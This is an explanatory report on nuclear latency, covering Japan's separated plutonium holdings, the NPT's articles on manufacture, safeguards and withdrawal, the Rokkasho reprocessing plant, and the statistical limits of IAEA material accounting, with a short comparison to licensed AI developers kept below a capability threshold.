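# Nuclear latency under full safeguards compliance: Japan's plutonium and the question of licensed AI developers near a prohibited threshold

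## What is nuclear latency, and why is it legal?

Nuclear latency is the condition of a state that has the material, plants and skills to build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but has not built one. Japan is the clearest case. At the end of 2025 it owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium (plutonium chemically extracted from used reactor fuel), most of it stored in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could build a first bomb. At that rate Japan owns enough for about 5,500 bombs. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region* (Carlson, 2022) lists six states that the IAEA has found in breach of their inspection agreements (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), and Japan is not among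 them.

A country can be close to having a nuclear bomb and still comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because ordinary civil nuclear work produces the materials for one, and the treaty forbids the bomb but allows the materials under inspection.

### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. A state that wants to make its own must be able to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and the difficulty of learning to do either is still a major obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons.

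Mined uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily enough to drive a reactor or a bomb. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium has about 90 per cent. Enrichment raises this share, usually by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a series of linked centrifuges that partly separate the lighter molecules from the heavier ones. The machines that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material, which is why Iran's centrifuge plants have been the main source of concern about that country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025). Carlson sees no technical barrier to making this switch with any established enrichment technology, and thinks that reconfiguring a centrifuge plant could take only weeks or even days.

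Reactor fuel is also much closer to weapon grade than it appears from the percentages. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 per cent enrichment, which is enough for a power station, only 19 of the 140 are left. Carlson estimates that reaching this level takes almost nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

The scale of commercial enrichment makes the problem worse. By Carlson's figures, a typical power reactor needs about 110,000 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a year, while 5,000 SWU a year is enough to make the uranium for one bomb, or fewer than 1,000 if the plant starts from reactor-grade material. A plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make the uranium for about twenty bombs a year instead. Even a small commercial plant has a capacity of two or three million SWU a year.

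Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor as uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it leaves the reactor in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically extracts the plutonium and the leftover uranium, which civil programmes aim to reuse. Fuel makers can blend plutonium and uranium oxides into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for ordinary reactors, or supply fast breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium from uranium-238 as they run. The early nuclear industry expected uranium to become scarce and expensive, and planned to make it last longer by reusing spent fuel.

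Carlson regards reprocessing as more of a problem than enrichment because a reprocessing plant separates bomb material in normal operation and usually has a good deal on hand, while an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel would have to depart from normal operation to produce any. A modern reprocessing plant can treat 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium, a thousand times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms. The states that have built plutonium weapons preferred plutonium from fuel that had spent only a short time in the reactor, but in principle almost all plutonium can be used.

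To turn nuclear material into a usable weapon, a state must design the device, shape and test the explosive lenses that compress its core, build the electronics and the neutron source, and find a way to deliver the weapon, for which most governments would want ballistic missiles. Much of this work, taken piece by piece, has other uses, and much of it needs no nuclear material, which matters for the law.

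### Latency, hedging and breakout

Latency comes in degrees. Carlson applies the term to states without nuclear weapons that run enrichment or reprocessing plants under a peaceful programme. In 2022 he listed six: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands, of which only Japan could reprocess. He would consider adding states that once had such plants, depending on how fast they could rebuild them. Writers often use "threshold state" for a state that needs little more than a decision and a short period of work to build a weapon, though some use it for any latent state.

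Breakout is a state's move, openly or in secret, from a permitted position to a nuclear weapon. Breakout time is how long this would take from the state's current position. Warning time is the time other governments have between detecting the breakout and its completion. A state could have a breakout time of three months and still give its neighbours no warning time, if they detected the breakout only after it was complete.

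Hedging, unlike these terms, concerns motive. It means keeping or building latency on purpose, so that a weapon remains an option. Scholars of Japan most readily cite two definitions. In 2002 Ariel Levite, quoted in Kurosaki's *Nuclear energy and nuclear-weapon potential* (2017), defined hedging as a national strategy of maintaining, "or at least appearing to maintain", a workable option for acquiring nuclear weapons fairly rapidly, within several weeks to a few years, using the state's own technical capacity. *Dynamic institutionalization*, a history of Japan's nuclear policies, adopts Scott Sagan's 2011 definition, which requires only a "deliberate action by a government" that makes a later weapons programme easier.

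The definitions of hedging disagree in some cases. A government that lets its neighbours believe it has a capacity it lacks is hedging under Levite's definition, but not necessarily under Sagan's. Sagan's definition also covers a government that quietly trains weapons physicists for a bomb it could not build for twenty years, which Levite's time limit excludes. Carlson's definition is narrower than both, since he takes hedging to imply that the state is already doing some weapons work and developing or acquiring missiles or other means of delivery. All three treat hedging as a policy, so possessing the plants is not enough to establish it.

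Latency without hedging is therefore possible, and it probably exists. Germany and the Netherlands are partners with Britain in Urenco, one of the two dominant sellers of enrichment on the world market, and their plants could make weapon-grade uranium. Carlson suggests that the only visible sign of a hedge may be an enrichment or reprocessing programme without a convincing technical or economic reason. The Urenco partners show no such sign, because their plants have customers. Japan's case is less clear. Levite called it the most salient example of hedging to date, while Kurosaki, working from government studies of the 1960s, concluded that Japan's civil programme clearly gave it a latent capability that nobody had deliberately set out to develop. *Dynamic institutionalization* likewise finds latency but no hedge. The disagreement is over evidence of Japan's motives, and all sides accept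 that it has the capability.

A state that built the plants for peaceful purposes still has the option of using them for a weapons program later. As Carlson puts it, "what is unthinkable today might be considered a necessity tomorrow".

### What the treaty requires

Japan is bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which it ratified in 1976. The treaty's text, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, divides members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Four articles determine how close such a state may lawfully come to having a bomb.

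Under Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a non-nuclear-weapon state undertakes not to receive nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, from anyone; not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them; and not to seek or receive help in manufacturing them. The article does not mention enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium or readiness.

Under Article III the state accepts safeguards, which are the IAEA's accounting, inspection and surveillance of nuclear material. Their sole stated purpose is to verify that the state is keeping its treaty obligations, to prevent it from diverting nuclear energy from peaceful uses to weapons. They apply to all the uranium and plutonium in all the state's peaceful activities, wherever it is. The treaty also requires inspectors to avoid hampering the state's economic or technological development. The state must therefore declare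 its material and open it to inspection, and it can lawfully meet that duty whether it holds 40 grams or 40 tonnes.

Safeguards focus on nuclear material, so weapons work that uses none is subject to weaker legal controls. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, reported in 2006 that the agency had limited authority to investigate possible weapons activity without some link to nuclear material. The Congressional Research Service says the agency may ask to visit a place without showing such a link, but IAEA member states disagree on how much access it is then entitled to.

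Article IV preserves the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. (Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from passing on weapons or helping others get them.) Parties also have a right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. People have disagreed ever since about whether the right to nuclear energy covers enrichment and reprocessing or only power reactors. They also disagree about whether a state that breaks its safeguards agreement forfeits the right, because the condition mentions Articles I and II but not Article III, which covers safeguards.

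The drafters could have settled the question of enrichment and reprocessing plants by naming them in the treaty. According to Carlson, Washington and Moscow worried about the spread of both technologies, but negotiators expected that only a few advanced states would master either one and that those states would sell the service to everyone else. British officials warned American officials that centrifuges would undermine the treaty, but the draft did not change.

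Article X lets a party withdraw from the treaty if "it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, so each party judges for itself whether it has grounds to leave. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, with a statement of the events. North Korea is the only state to have used the article. It gave notice on 12 March 1993 and, by the dates in Sokolski (2025), in *International Nuclear Controls*, suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day short of the three months. It declared the withdrawal final on 10 January 2003 and tested a weapon on 9 October 2006. North Korea was not an example of latency under compliance, since the IAEA had already found it in breach in 1993. The parties have also never given the IAEA the guidance it sought on whether the withdrawal was valid. Still, under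 Article X a state could build up plutonium under inspection for decades without breaking any rule, then leave on three months' notice with the plutonium and the plants still on its territory.

### Where "manufacture" begins

The scope of Article II depends on the verb "manufacture", which the treaty does not define. To make a weapon, a state mines uranium, enriches it or breeds plutonium, casts metal, machines parts and assembles a device. Diplomats argued during the negotiations about at which of these steps the ban should begin, and Sokolski, who directs a Washington non-proliferation institute, has collected what several of them said. In February 1966, Alva Myrdal of Sweden described "a long ladder with many rungs" and thought that prohibiting only the final act of manufacture would come too late. A month later the Burmese delegate, U Maung Maung Gyi, went further. He argued that a promise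 not to manufacture weapons would in effect mean giving up the production of fissile material, because that production is the first essential step. Henri Eschauzier of the Netherlands took the opposite position in May 1968. He held that suppliers could not deny a state knowledge, materials or equipment until somebody had clearly established that it would use them for weapons.

The reading that has prevailed is close to the Dutch one. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave it to the Senate in a statement that James Acton's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008) reproduces. Foster judged an activity by its purpose. Facts indicating that the purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". Building a prototype would count as manufacture, and so would producing components useful only in a bomb. Placing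 an activity under safeguards would not settle the question, though it would help to allay suspicion. The activities that Foster said the United States would not regard as violations in themselves included uranium enrichment, stockpiling fissile material for a peaceful programme, plutonium-fuelled reactors, fast breeders and research on the properties of plutonium metal, provided the work was under safeguards.

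Foster's testimony comes close to describing Japan's programme, most of which did not yet exist. It is one government's account of a treaty with many parties, and Acton doubts that a paragraph of Senate testimony settles the law. He also points out that the test depends on peaceful intent, which he thinks nobody can determine in practice. However, the arms-control historian Josef Goldblat found that no one had challenged Foster's criteria, and the conduct of states fits them. All six of the IAEA's findings of non-compliance involved enrichment or reprocessing technology that the state had developed or acquired in secret. The agency has never found a state non-compliant for running declared plants under inspection.

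Sokolski argues for a stricter reading of the treaty. Its first three articles derive from the Irish resolutions at the United Nations, which treated small research reactors as safe, and large reactors and the making of nuclear fuel as potentially dangerous. He argues that if the NPT is to be a non-proliferation treaty, the rights in Article IV and the right to withdraw in Article X must yield to Articles I to III. This is a coherent case for what the parties ought to agree on, but it is weaker as an account of what they did agree on, because Myrdal and Gyi put the earlier stopping point plainly to the negotiators in 1966 and the 1968 treaty has no clause that adopts it.

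Foster's test is hard to apply to hedging because it concerns the purpose of acquiring a bomb. A government that hedges may keep a reprocessing plant partly to have the option of building one later. If it only separates plutonium under inspection, it probably stays within the treaty, even if its ministers admit the motive. If it starts making parts that have no use outside a bomb, it violates the treaty, whatever it says about its intentions.

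For non-nuclear-weapon states, the NPT bans weapons and the diversion of material to them, but it sets no ceiling on the material itself. This has allowed large civil stocks to build up. At the end of 2018, by Carlson's figures, there were 349 tonnes of separated plutonium in civil hands and 220 tonnes in military programmes. Restraints on quantity come from outside the treaty. Suppliers of nuclear technology can require their consent before a customer reprocesses. Under international guidelines, plutonium holders are meant to balance supply and demand, but weak demand has prevented this. Japan also has domestic commitments. NTI's *Japan Nuclear Overview* lists a 1955 law that confines nuclear energy to peaceful purposes and a 1968 parliamentary pledge not to manufacture, possess or admit nuclear weapons. The pledge not to admit them goes beyond the NPT, which lets an ally station its own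 weapons on a member's soil as long as the ally keeps control of them. A later Japanese government could revise these domestic commitments without breaking the treaty.

### The question for AI developers

A similar position could arise in artificial intelligence if governments began to license it. Developers train an AI model by using computers to adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well on its training data and tasks. Whoever has the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and it gives a rough advance estimate of how capable the model will be. Under a licensing regime, developers could train frontier models, the most capable of their day, only with permission and under common rules, with inspections. The licence would forbid them to pass some threshold,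 which regulators might set as a level of capability or an amount of training compute. A developer could then have the chips, weights and staff to cross that threshold quickly while complying with every rule. This situation can be called AI latency. General licensing of frontier AI was still a proposal in October 2026, so the comparison with Japan is relevant to the design of such a regime, which could still include the limit on quantity that the NPT lacks.

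## What plutonium does Japan hold, and how did it come to hold it?

Japan's government publishes figures for the country's plutonium holdings every year, by plant and to the kilogram. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, puts the total at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan, 21.7 in Britain and 12.8 in France.

The total had not changed in a year, but the amount in Japan had grown from 8.6 tonnes because of a single delivery. A French plant had made 1,283 kg of Japan's plutonium into MOX fuel for Kansai Electric Power's Takahama station, and the fuel reached Japan late in 2025. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), which supervises plutonium policy, counted 32 fuel assemblies in the shipment, so each holds about 40 kg of plutonium, five times the IAEA's significant quantity. Japan separated no plutonium in 2025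 and put none into a reactor. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, reported the same for the previous year in *Status of plutonium management in Japan in 2024*.

The table sets out the Cabinet Office's figures. Its last column shows how many times 8 kg goes into each amount, rounded down.

| Place | Form | Plutonium (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
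| Reprocessing plants at Tokai and Rokkasho | Mostly MOX powder | 3,781 | 472 |
| Fuel fabrication facility at Tokai | MOX powder and material in process | 3,267 | 408 |
| Same facility | Finished fuel | 640 | 80 |
| Power reactors | Fresh MOX fuel | 1,700 | 212 |
| Fast reactors Joyo and Monju | Fresh fuel | 411 | 51 |
| Research facilities | Mostly fuel for experiments | 113 | 14 |
| **All in Japan** | | **9,911** | **1,238** |
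| Britain | Separated plutonium awaiting use | 21,693 | 2,711 |
| France | Separated plutonium awaiting use | 12,788 | 1,598 |
| **All owned by Japan** | | **44,392** | **5,549** |

No other state without nuclear weapons has a comparable stock of separated plutonium. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation working group put Japan's share of the total held by such states at 95 per cent in *Aiming for reduction in plutonium stocks and adoption of new international norms* (2019).

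### What the bomb counts mean

The larger count, 5,549, is based on ownership. Japan owns the 34.5 tonnes in Europe, but the material is held in Britain and France, both nuclear-weapon states, and Japan could not use it for bombs unless the British or French government sent it. The overseas stock therefore adds almost nothing to Japan's ability to break out, except for any plutonium that has already returned as fuel.

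The smaller count, 1,238, is closer to what Japan could physically use. About 7 tonnes of the domestic plutonium is powder or material in process, and the remaining 2.9 tonnes is in finished fuel. To make bomb metal from the powder, chemists would have to dissolve it, separate the plutonium from the uranium and reduce the plutonium to metal. With finished fuel, they would first have to cut open sealed metal rods and dissolve the hard ceramic pellets inside. Rokkasho's powder is half plutonium, so 16 kg of it (counting only the heavy metal) contains one significant quantity, or 8 kg. Fuel for power reactors is typically 4 to 9 per cent plutonium, so the same 8 kg is spread through roughly 90 to 200 kg of it. But fresh fuel lacks the intense radioactivity that protects spent fuel, and the chemistry is familiar to anyone who runs a reprocessing plant.

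The divisor is debatable too. The IAEA's 8 kg allows for losses in manufacture, while the Sasakawa group counted 6 kg for each Nagasaki-type bomb, which would raise the domestic figure to about 1,650. The choice hardly matters for latency, because a first arsenal would need a small fraction of either number, and plutonium beyond that does not shorten the time to a first bomb.

### Whether reactor-grade plutonium makes a bomb

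The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into heavier isotopes, mainly plutonium-240. Weapon-grade plutonium is about 93 per cent plutonium-239. By the Cabinet Office's figures, only 67 per cent of the plutonium in Japan is fissile, counting both plutonium-239 and plutonium-241.

Some nuclear-energy experts conclude that using reactor-grade plutonium in weapons would be impractical. Its plutonium-240 gives off neutrons spontaneously, and a stray neutron can start the chain reaction before the explosives have finished compressing the core. The bomb then blows apart early and releases only part of its intended energy. Reactor-grade plutonium also gives off more heat and radiation than weapons-grade plutonium. The heat can damage the explosives around it, and the radiation makes it harder to handle.

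The IAEA does not accept this conclusion. Its 8 kg figure applies to plutonium of any isotopic mix, except material that is at least 80 per cent plutonium-238, which is used as a heat source for spacecraft. The Sasakawa group, whose members included a former vice chairman of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, agreed with the agency. So did the US Department of Energy, which judged in a 1997 assessment that even a first-generation design would reliably yield one or a few kilotons with reactor-grade plutonium, and that an advanced weapon state could get results close to those from weapon-grade material.

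In 1962 the United States exploded a device made with what it called reactor-grade plutonium. Sceptics point out that the US government has never published the isotopic mix, and that the term then covered any plutonium with more than 7 per cent plutonium-240, so the test material may have been much better suited to weapons than what a modern power reactor discharges. This makes the test weaker evidence about Japan's stock, though the physics behind the 1997 assessment does not depend on the test.

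The IAEA's view that Japan's plutonium could be used to make a nuclear weapon is more convincing than the sceptics' view, because a bomb with an uncertain yield of a kiloton or more is still a nuclear weapon. But the sceptics have a point about what a government would choose. If Japan wanted light, predictable warheads for missiles, it might prefer to make new plutonium by irradiating fuel briefly, even though this would take longer than using its existing stock.

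### A stock built up for breeder reactors

Japan has no uranium of its own. Since 1956 its policy has been to get as much energy as it can from the uranium it imports, according to *Japan's Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. Planners hoped to do this with fast breeder reactors. These need separated plutonium to start, so Japan began collecting plutonium before it had the reactors.

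Some of Japan's plutonium came from a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai, north of Tokyo, which treated 1,140 tonnes of spent fuel between 1977 and 2009. The plant could handle at most 90 tonnes a year, far too little for a growing fleet of power stations, so the utilities had most of their reprocessing done abroad. The state-owned British Nuclear Fuels treated 4,193 tonnes of Japanese fuel, and the French company now named Orano treated 2,944 tonnes. The last spent fuel left for Europe in 1998. The contracts required Japan to take back the high-level waste, set in glass, and the utilities expected to bring back the plutonium as they found uses for it.

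The first plutonium came back in 1992, as pure oxide for Monju, a prototype breeder reactor on the Sea of Japan coast that started up in 1994. In December 1995 Monju leaked sodium, its liquid-metal coolant, which burns in air, and the operator concealed video of the damage. The reactor stayed shut until May 2010. That August a refuelling device weighing about three tonnes fell into the reactor vessel, and Monju never ran again. The government decided to scrap it in December 2016 and now expects to spend more than 375 billion yen on dismantling it.

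By then, utilities had turned to another use for the plutonium. Under a programme dating from 1994, they planned to burn about nine tonnes of it a year as MOX fuel in 16 to 18 ordinary reactors. Local opposition slowed the plan, and British Nuclear Fuels damaged it further by falsifying quality-control data on fuel for the Takahama plant. That fuel went back to Britain in 2002. The first commercial reactor began running on MOX only in late 2009. By early 2011 four were using it, including unit 3 at Fukushima Daiichi, which melted down that March.

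After the Fukushima accident, every Japanese reactor stopped for a time. Fourteen had restarted by January 2026, according to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press (*柏崎刈羽、今月２０日にも再稼働*, 2026). Only four of the reactors now running burn MOX. The Atomic Energy Commission expects them to use about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in each of fiscal 2026 (the year to March 2027) and fiscal 2027, and none in fiscal 2028. At 0.7 tonnes a year, Japan would need more than sixty years to use up the plutonium it already owns, even if it separated no more. Chubu Electric took delivery of MOX fuel for its Hamaoka station in 2009 but has never loaded any, and it still has 213 kg of plutonium in MOX.

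Japan has no firm date for using its research plutonium. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Announcement of Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) forecasts a holding of about 3.6 tonnes. The agency plans to use it in Joyo, an experimental fast reactor, once Joyo restarts, but lists the amount it will use over the next three years as undecided.

### Rokkasho

Japan meant to replace Tokai and the European contracts with a full-scale reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Honshu. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), owned largely by the power companies, began building it in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997, according to XM's *Japan Nuclear Fuel says reprocessing plant completion delayed due to screening process*. Trial runs there produced powder containing 3.6 tonnes of plutonium from 425 tonnes of spent fuel. That powder is probably most of what Japan's two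 reprocessing plants now hold.

The furnaces that melt the leftover waste into glass then failed, and JNFL had to redesign them. By the time JNFL was ready to commission the plant in 2013, Japan's new safety regulator was writing stricter rules. The regulator accepted the plant's basic safety case in 2020 but still had to approve the detailed design and construction plans. In August 2024 JNFL postponed completion for the 27th time, to the end of March 2027. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024), attributed much of the delay to JNFL's model of the ground beneath the plant, on which its earthquake calculations depend.

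JNFL will probably miss that date too. *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the governor of Aomori, the prefecture that hosts the plant, said completion "will definitely be delayed", while the national government insisted that the deadline stood. On 3 July 2026 an official of the national energy agency conceded to the governor that completion might slip. The governor asked for a new schedule that JNFL could realistically keep (Saitama Shimbun, *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」*, 2026). In September the Japan Times still saw no clear path forward for the fuel cycle (*Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026, reposted by nuclear-news).

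Rokkasho would not start separating plutonium immediately after completion. In its operating plan, issued early in 2026, JNFL expects to separate none in fiscal 2026 and at most 0.6 tonnes in fiscal 2027, from solutions and liquids. It plans to start cutting up spent fuel in fiscal 2028 and expects to recover at most 1.4 tonnes of plutonium that year. In 2025, it had still planned to start cutting in late fiscal 2027, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025). Output would rise after new waste furnaces are installed, and the plant could reach its full capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year in 2032.

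The plan implies about 8 kg of plutonium, or one significant quantity, per tonne of spent fuel. Full operation would then produce roughly 6.6 tonnes a year, somewhat less than Carlson's round figure of 8 tonnes for a plant of this size. A one per cent measurement error on 6.6 tonnes would equal about eight significant quantities.

Japan designed Rokkasho to keep loose plutonium to a minimum. The plant mixes the plutonium with an equal part of uranium before the powder leaves the process, and a fuel factory next door is supposed to turn the powder into MOX fuel straight away. But JNFL does not expect the factory to start making fuel until fiscal 2030. If reprocessing begins on schedule, the plant would produce powder containing about 2.7 tonnes of plutonium in the three years before then, or about 340 significant quantities. The Atomic Energy Commission forecasts that Japan's total could reach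 45.0 tonnes in March 2029, more than it holds today. It also forecasts that plutonium separated at Rokkasho will take about four years to reach a power station as fuel.

The Commission calls this increase temporary and wants the operators to bring the stock down afterwards, in line with Japan's pledge to hold no plutonium without a purpose. But the Sasakawa group cited a calculation by Shutaro Takeda that, with Rokkasho running, the stock would shrink only a little unless at least 13 reactors burned MOX.

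### The plutonium in Britain

Almost half of Japan's plutonium is at Sellafield in north-west England. Japanese utilities had expected British Nuclear Fuels to make it into MOX fuel there, but Britain closed its MOX plant in 2011. In January 2025 the British government decided to immobilise its civil plutonium, locking it into a stable solid for eventual burial, rather than burn it as fuel. Britain reported 140.9 tonnes of civil plutonium on its soil at the end of 2024, including what it stores for Japan.

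The decision left Japan as owner of its 21.7 tonnes in Britain but removed the most obvious route for turning that material into fuel, since Britain now has no reason to build another MOX plant. Japan could send the plutonium to France, or exchange title with an owner whose plutonium is already there, but at 0.7 tonnes a year the French stock alone would last about eighteen years. Japan could also pay Britain to take the material. The Sasakawa group described a British proposal to take foreign owners' plutonium for payment and dispose of it along with Britain's own. In August 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office still described the overseas plutonium as future fuel for Japanese reactors.

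If Japan accepted such an offer, its declared total would fall to 22.7 tonnes, but the 1,238 significant quantities on its own territory would remain there. The Takahama delivery in 2025 left the declared total unchanged but increased the plutonium on Japanese territory by 15 per cent. The declared total is therefore a misleading measure of how either event affects Japan's latency.

Another reprocessing contract may add to Japan's plutonium stock in France. In April 2026, the Japanese body that commissions reprocessing announced an agreement with Orano to treat about 200 tonnes of Kansai Electric's spent fuel.

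### Enrichment, rockets and people

Japan could also take the uranium route to a bomb. JNFL runs a centrifuge enrichment plant at Rokkasho, built with Japanese technology. The plant has seven groups of linked centrifuges, each rated at 150,000 SWU a year, but only one was operating in early 2026. JNFL wants to reach 450,000 SWU in 2029, and the regulator has approved its plans for upgraded machines, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body. By Carlson's figure of 5,000 SWU per bomb, the one working group could in principle make enough uranium for thirty bombs a year if JNFL reconfigured it, and three such groups could make enough for ninety. The plant is small by commercial standards and meets only a fraction of Japan's fuel needs.

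Japan also has a reserve of plutonium in spent fuel, which the Cabinet Office puts at about 201 tonnes. Nearly 27 tonnes of this is already at the reprocessing plants, but neither plant can now reprocess spent fuel on any scale. Tokai closed permanently after a 2014 decision.

Japan also has much of the technology for delivering a weapon. Its space programme has put satellites into orbit on large solid-fuel rockets, the M-V until 2006 and the smaller Epsilon since 2013. Solid fuel suits missiles because crews can store a loaded rocket for years and fire it at short notice. Japan's space engineers have also built capsules that survive re-entry, as a warhead must. Japan would still have to build a re-entry vehicle for a warhead, military guidance, and launchers that could survive an attack. Large solid-fuel rockets also remain difficult to build, and motors for Epsilon's successor exploded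 in ground tests in 2023 and 2024.

Workers with relevant skills are harder to count. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency has 3,200 staff at ten facilities and an annual budget of about 318 billion yen, and JNFL and the reactor builders employ many more people with related skills. Some of these workers have separated plutonium and made it into fuel. No Japanese organisation is known to have designed or tested the explosive parts of a bomb, and a government trying to build one quickly would probably have to wait longer for that work than for the plutonium.

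## What can inspectors detect, and how much warning do they give?

Safeguards have a narrower aim than preventing latency. The model agreement that treaty members sign with the IAEA sets the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful use to weapons or to purposes unknown, and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection (quoted in Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). Because diversion to an unknown purpose counts, the IAEA does not have to prove that a missing 8 kilograms went into a bomb.

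### What full compliance consists of

Japan complies through two agreements. The first is the comprehensive safeguards agreement that Article III requires, which also covers material the government fails to declare. Operators keep accounts for each plant and report changes in their stock, and the government must send the IAEA the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority counted 4,958 accounting reports for 2025. Three-quarters came from minor users, who are licensed to hold at most 300 grams of natural or depleted uranium and 900 grams of thorium.

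Inspectors then compare the accounts with the material. They can count fuel assemblies and test some of them with radiation detectors to detect dummies. Powders and liquids are harder to check, because inspectors must weigh them and send samples for chemical analysis. A plant that handles loose material normally stops once a year so the operator can clean out the equipment and measure everything. The difference between the accounts and this measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. Even a plant that has lost nothing reports some MUF, because no measurement is exact and powder sticks to the equipment.

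Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened a container, and camera footage can reveal movements the operator did not report. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* lists ways a state might still hide a diversion, such as borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection or overstating how much plutonium it has thrown away.

These measures mostly concern places the state has declared. Iraq's secret programme had no obvious link to its declared one, and by Carlson's account it went undetected for many years before 1991. The IAEA responded to such cases with a model Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997, and Japan's second agreement follows it. The protocol requires a state to report more of its activities, including uranium mines, and to let inspectors into more places. The IAEA made 25 visits to Japan under the protocol in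 2025. It also checked the design of Japanese plants 89 times.

If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force, the IAEA can draw its most favourable finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no sign that the state has diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or kept undeclared material or activities anywhere. In 2024 it drew this conclusion for 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 other states with both agreements, it could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful activities.

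Japan's delegate told the IAEA's board in June 2026 that Japan has received the broader conclusion every year since 2004 (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント(清水知足公使)(英語)*). The latest conclusion is a finding about what happened in 2025, and it does not address how much plutonium Japan holds or what a later government might do with it. IAEA analysts map the ways a state could acquire bomb material without judging whether it intends to use any of those ways. The agency describes its assurances as credible but says absolute assurance is impossible.

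### Why accounting misses small losses

The main technical doubt about safeguards concerns plants like Rokkasho, where tonnes of plutonium pass through pipes and tanks each year. Marvin Miller of MIT analyzed this problem in 1990, and *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) repeats his calculation.

Miller considered a plant of Rokkasho's size that measured its plutonium once a year. His result implies that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium passed through it annually. He assumed a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent, the IAEA's standard for reprocessing plants, so the typical error was about 75 kg. Even if nobody took any plutonium, the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) would vary from year to year by about that much in either direction.

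The IAEA therefore needs an alarm level, high enough that honest plants seldom reach it. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent of years, it must set the level at 1.645 times the typical error, or about 123 kg. A real loss of exactly 123 kg would then set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To detect a loss with 95 per cent probability, the loss must exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 times the typical error. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is therefore:

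E = 3.29 × σ × A

Here σ is the relative measurement uncertainty and A is the amount of plutonium processed between inventories. Miller calculated 246 kg, more than thirty significant quantities.

Under the same assumptions, removing one bomb's worth (8 kg) over the year would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the IAEA lowered the alarm level to 8 kg, a plant from which nothing was taken would set it off in almost half of all years, and inspectors would soon have to treat most alarms as errors.

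The formula gives about 46 kg, or nearly six significant quantities, for Rokkasho in fiscal 2028, when JNFL expects to separate at most 1.4 tonnes of plutonium. At the plant's full output of 6.6 tonnes a year, it gives about 217 kg.

The IAEA once used a looser target for large plants, based on what its instruments could realistically detect, but had dropped it by 1991. In 2001 it still expected an uncertainty of 1 per cent at reprocessing plants. Some critics think even the 8 kg target is too generous. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. That would lower the plutonium target to about 1 kg, far less than annual accounting could detect.

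### The case that inspectors can do better

Miller's figure is for one annual measurement with no other evidence, but inspectors at a modern plant have more evidence. With near-real-time accounting, the operator estimates the plutonium in the plant every few days or weeks while it runs. Less plutonium passes through between estimates, so the error is smaller. In one week, about 150 kg would pass through Miller's plant, and the formula would give a detectable loss of about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. Miller also showed that weekly inventories could detect the sudden removal of 8 kg.

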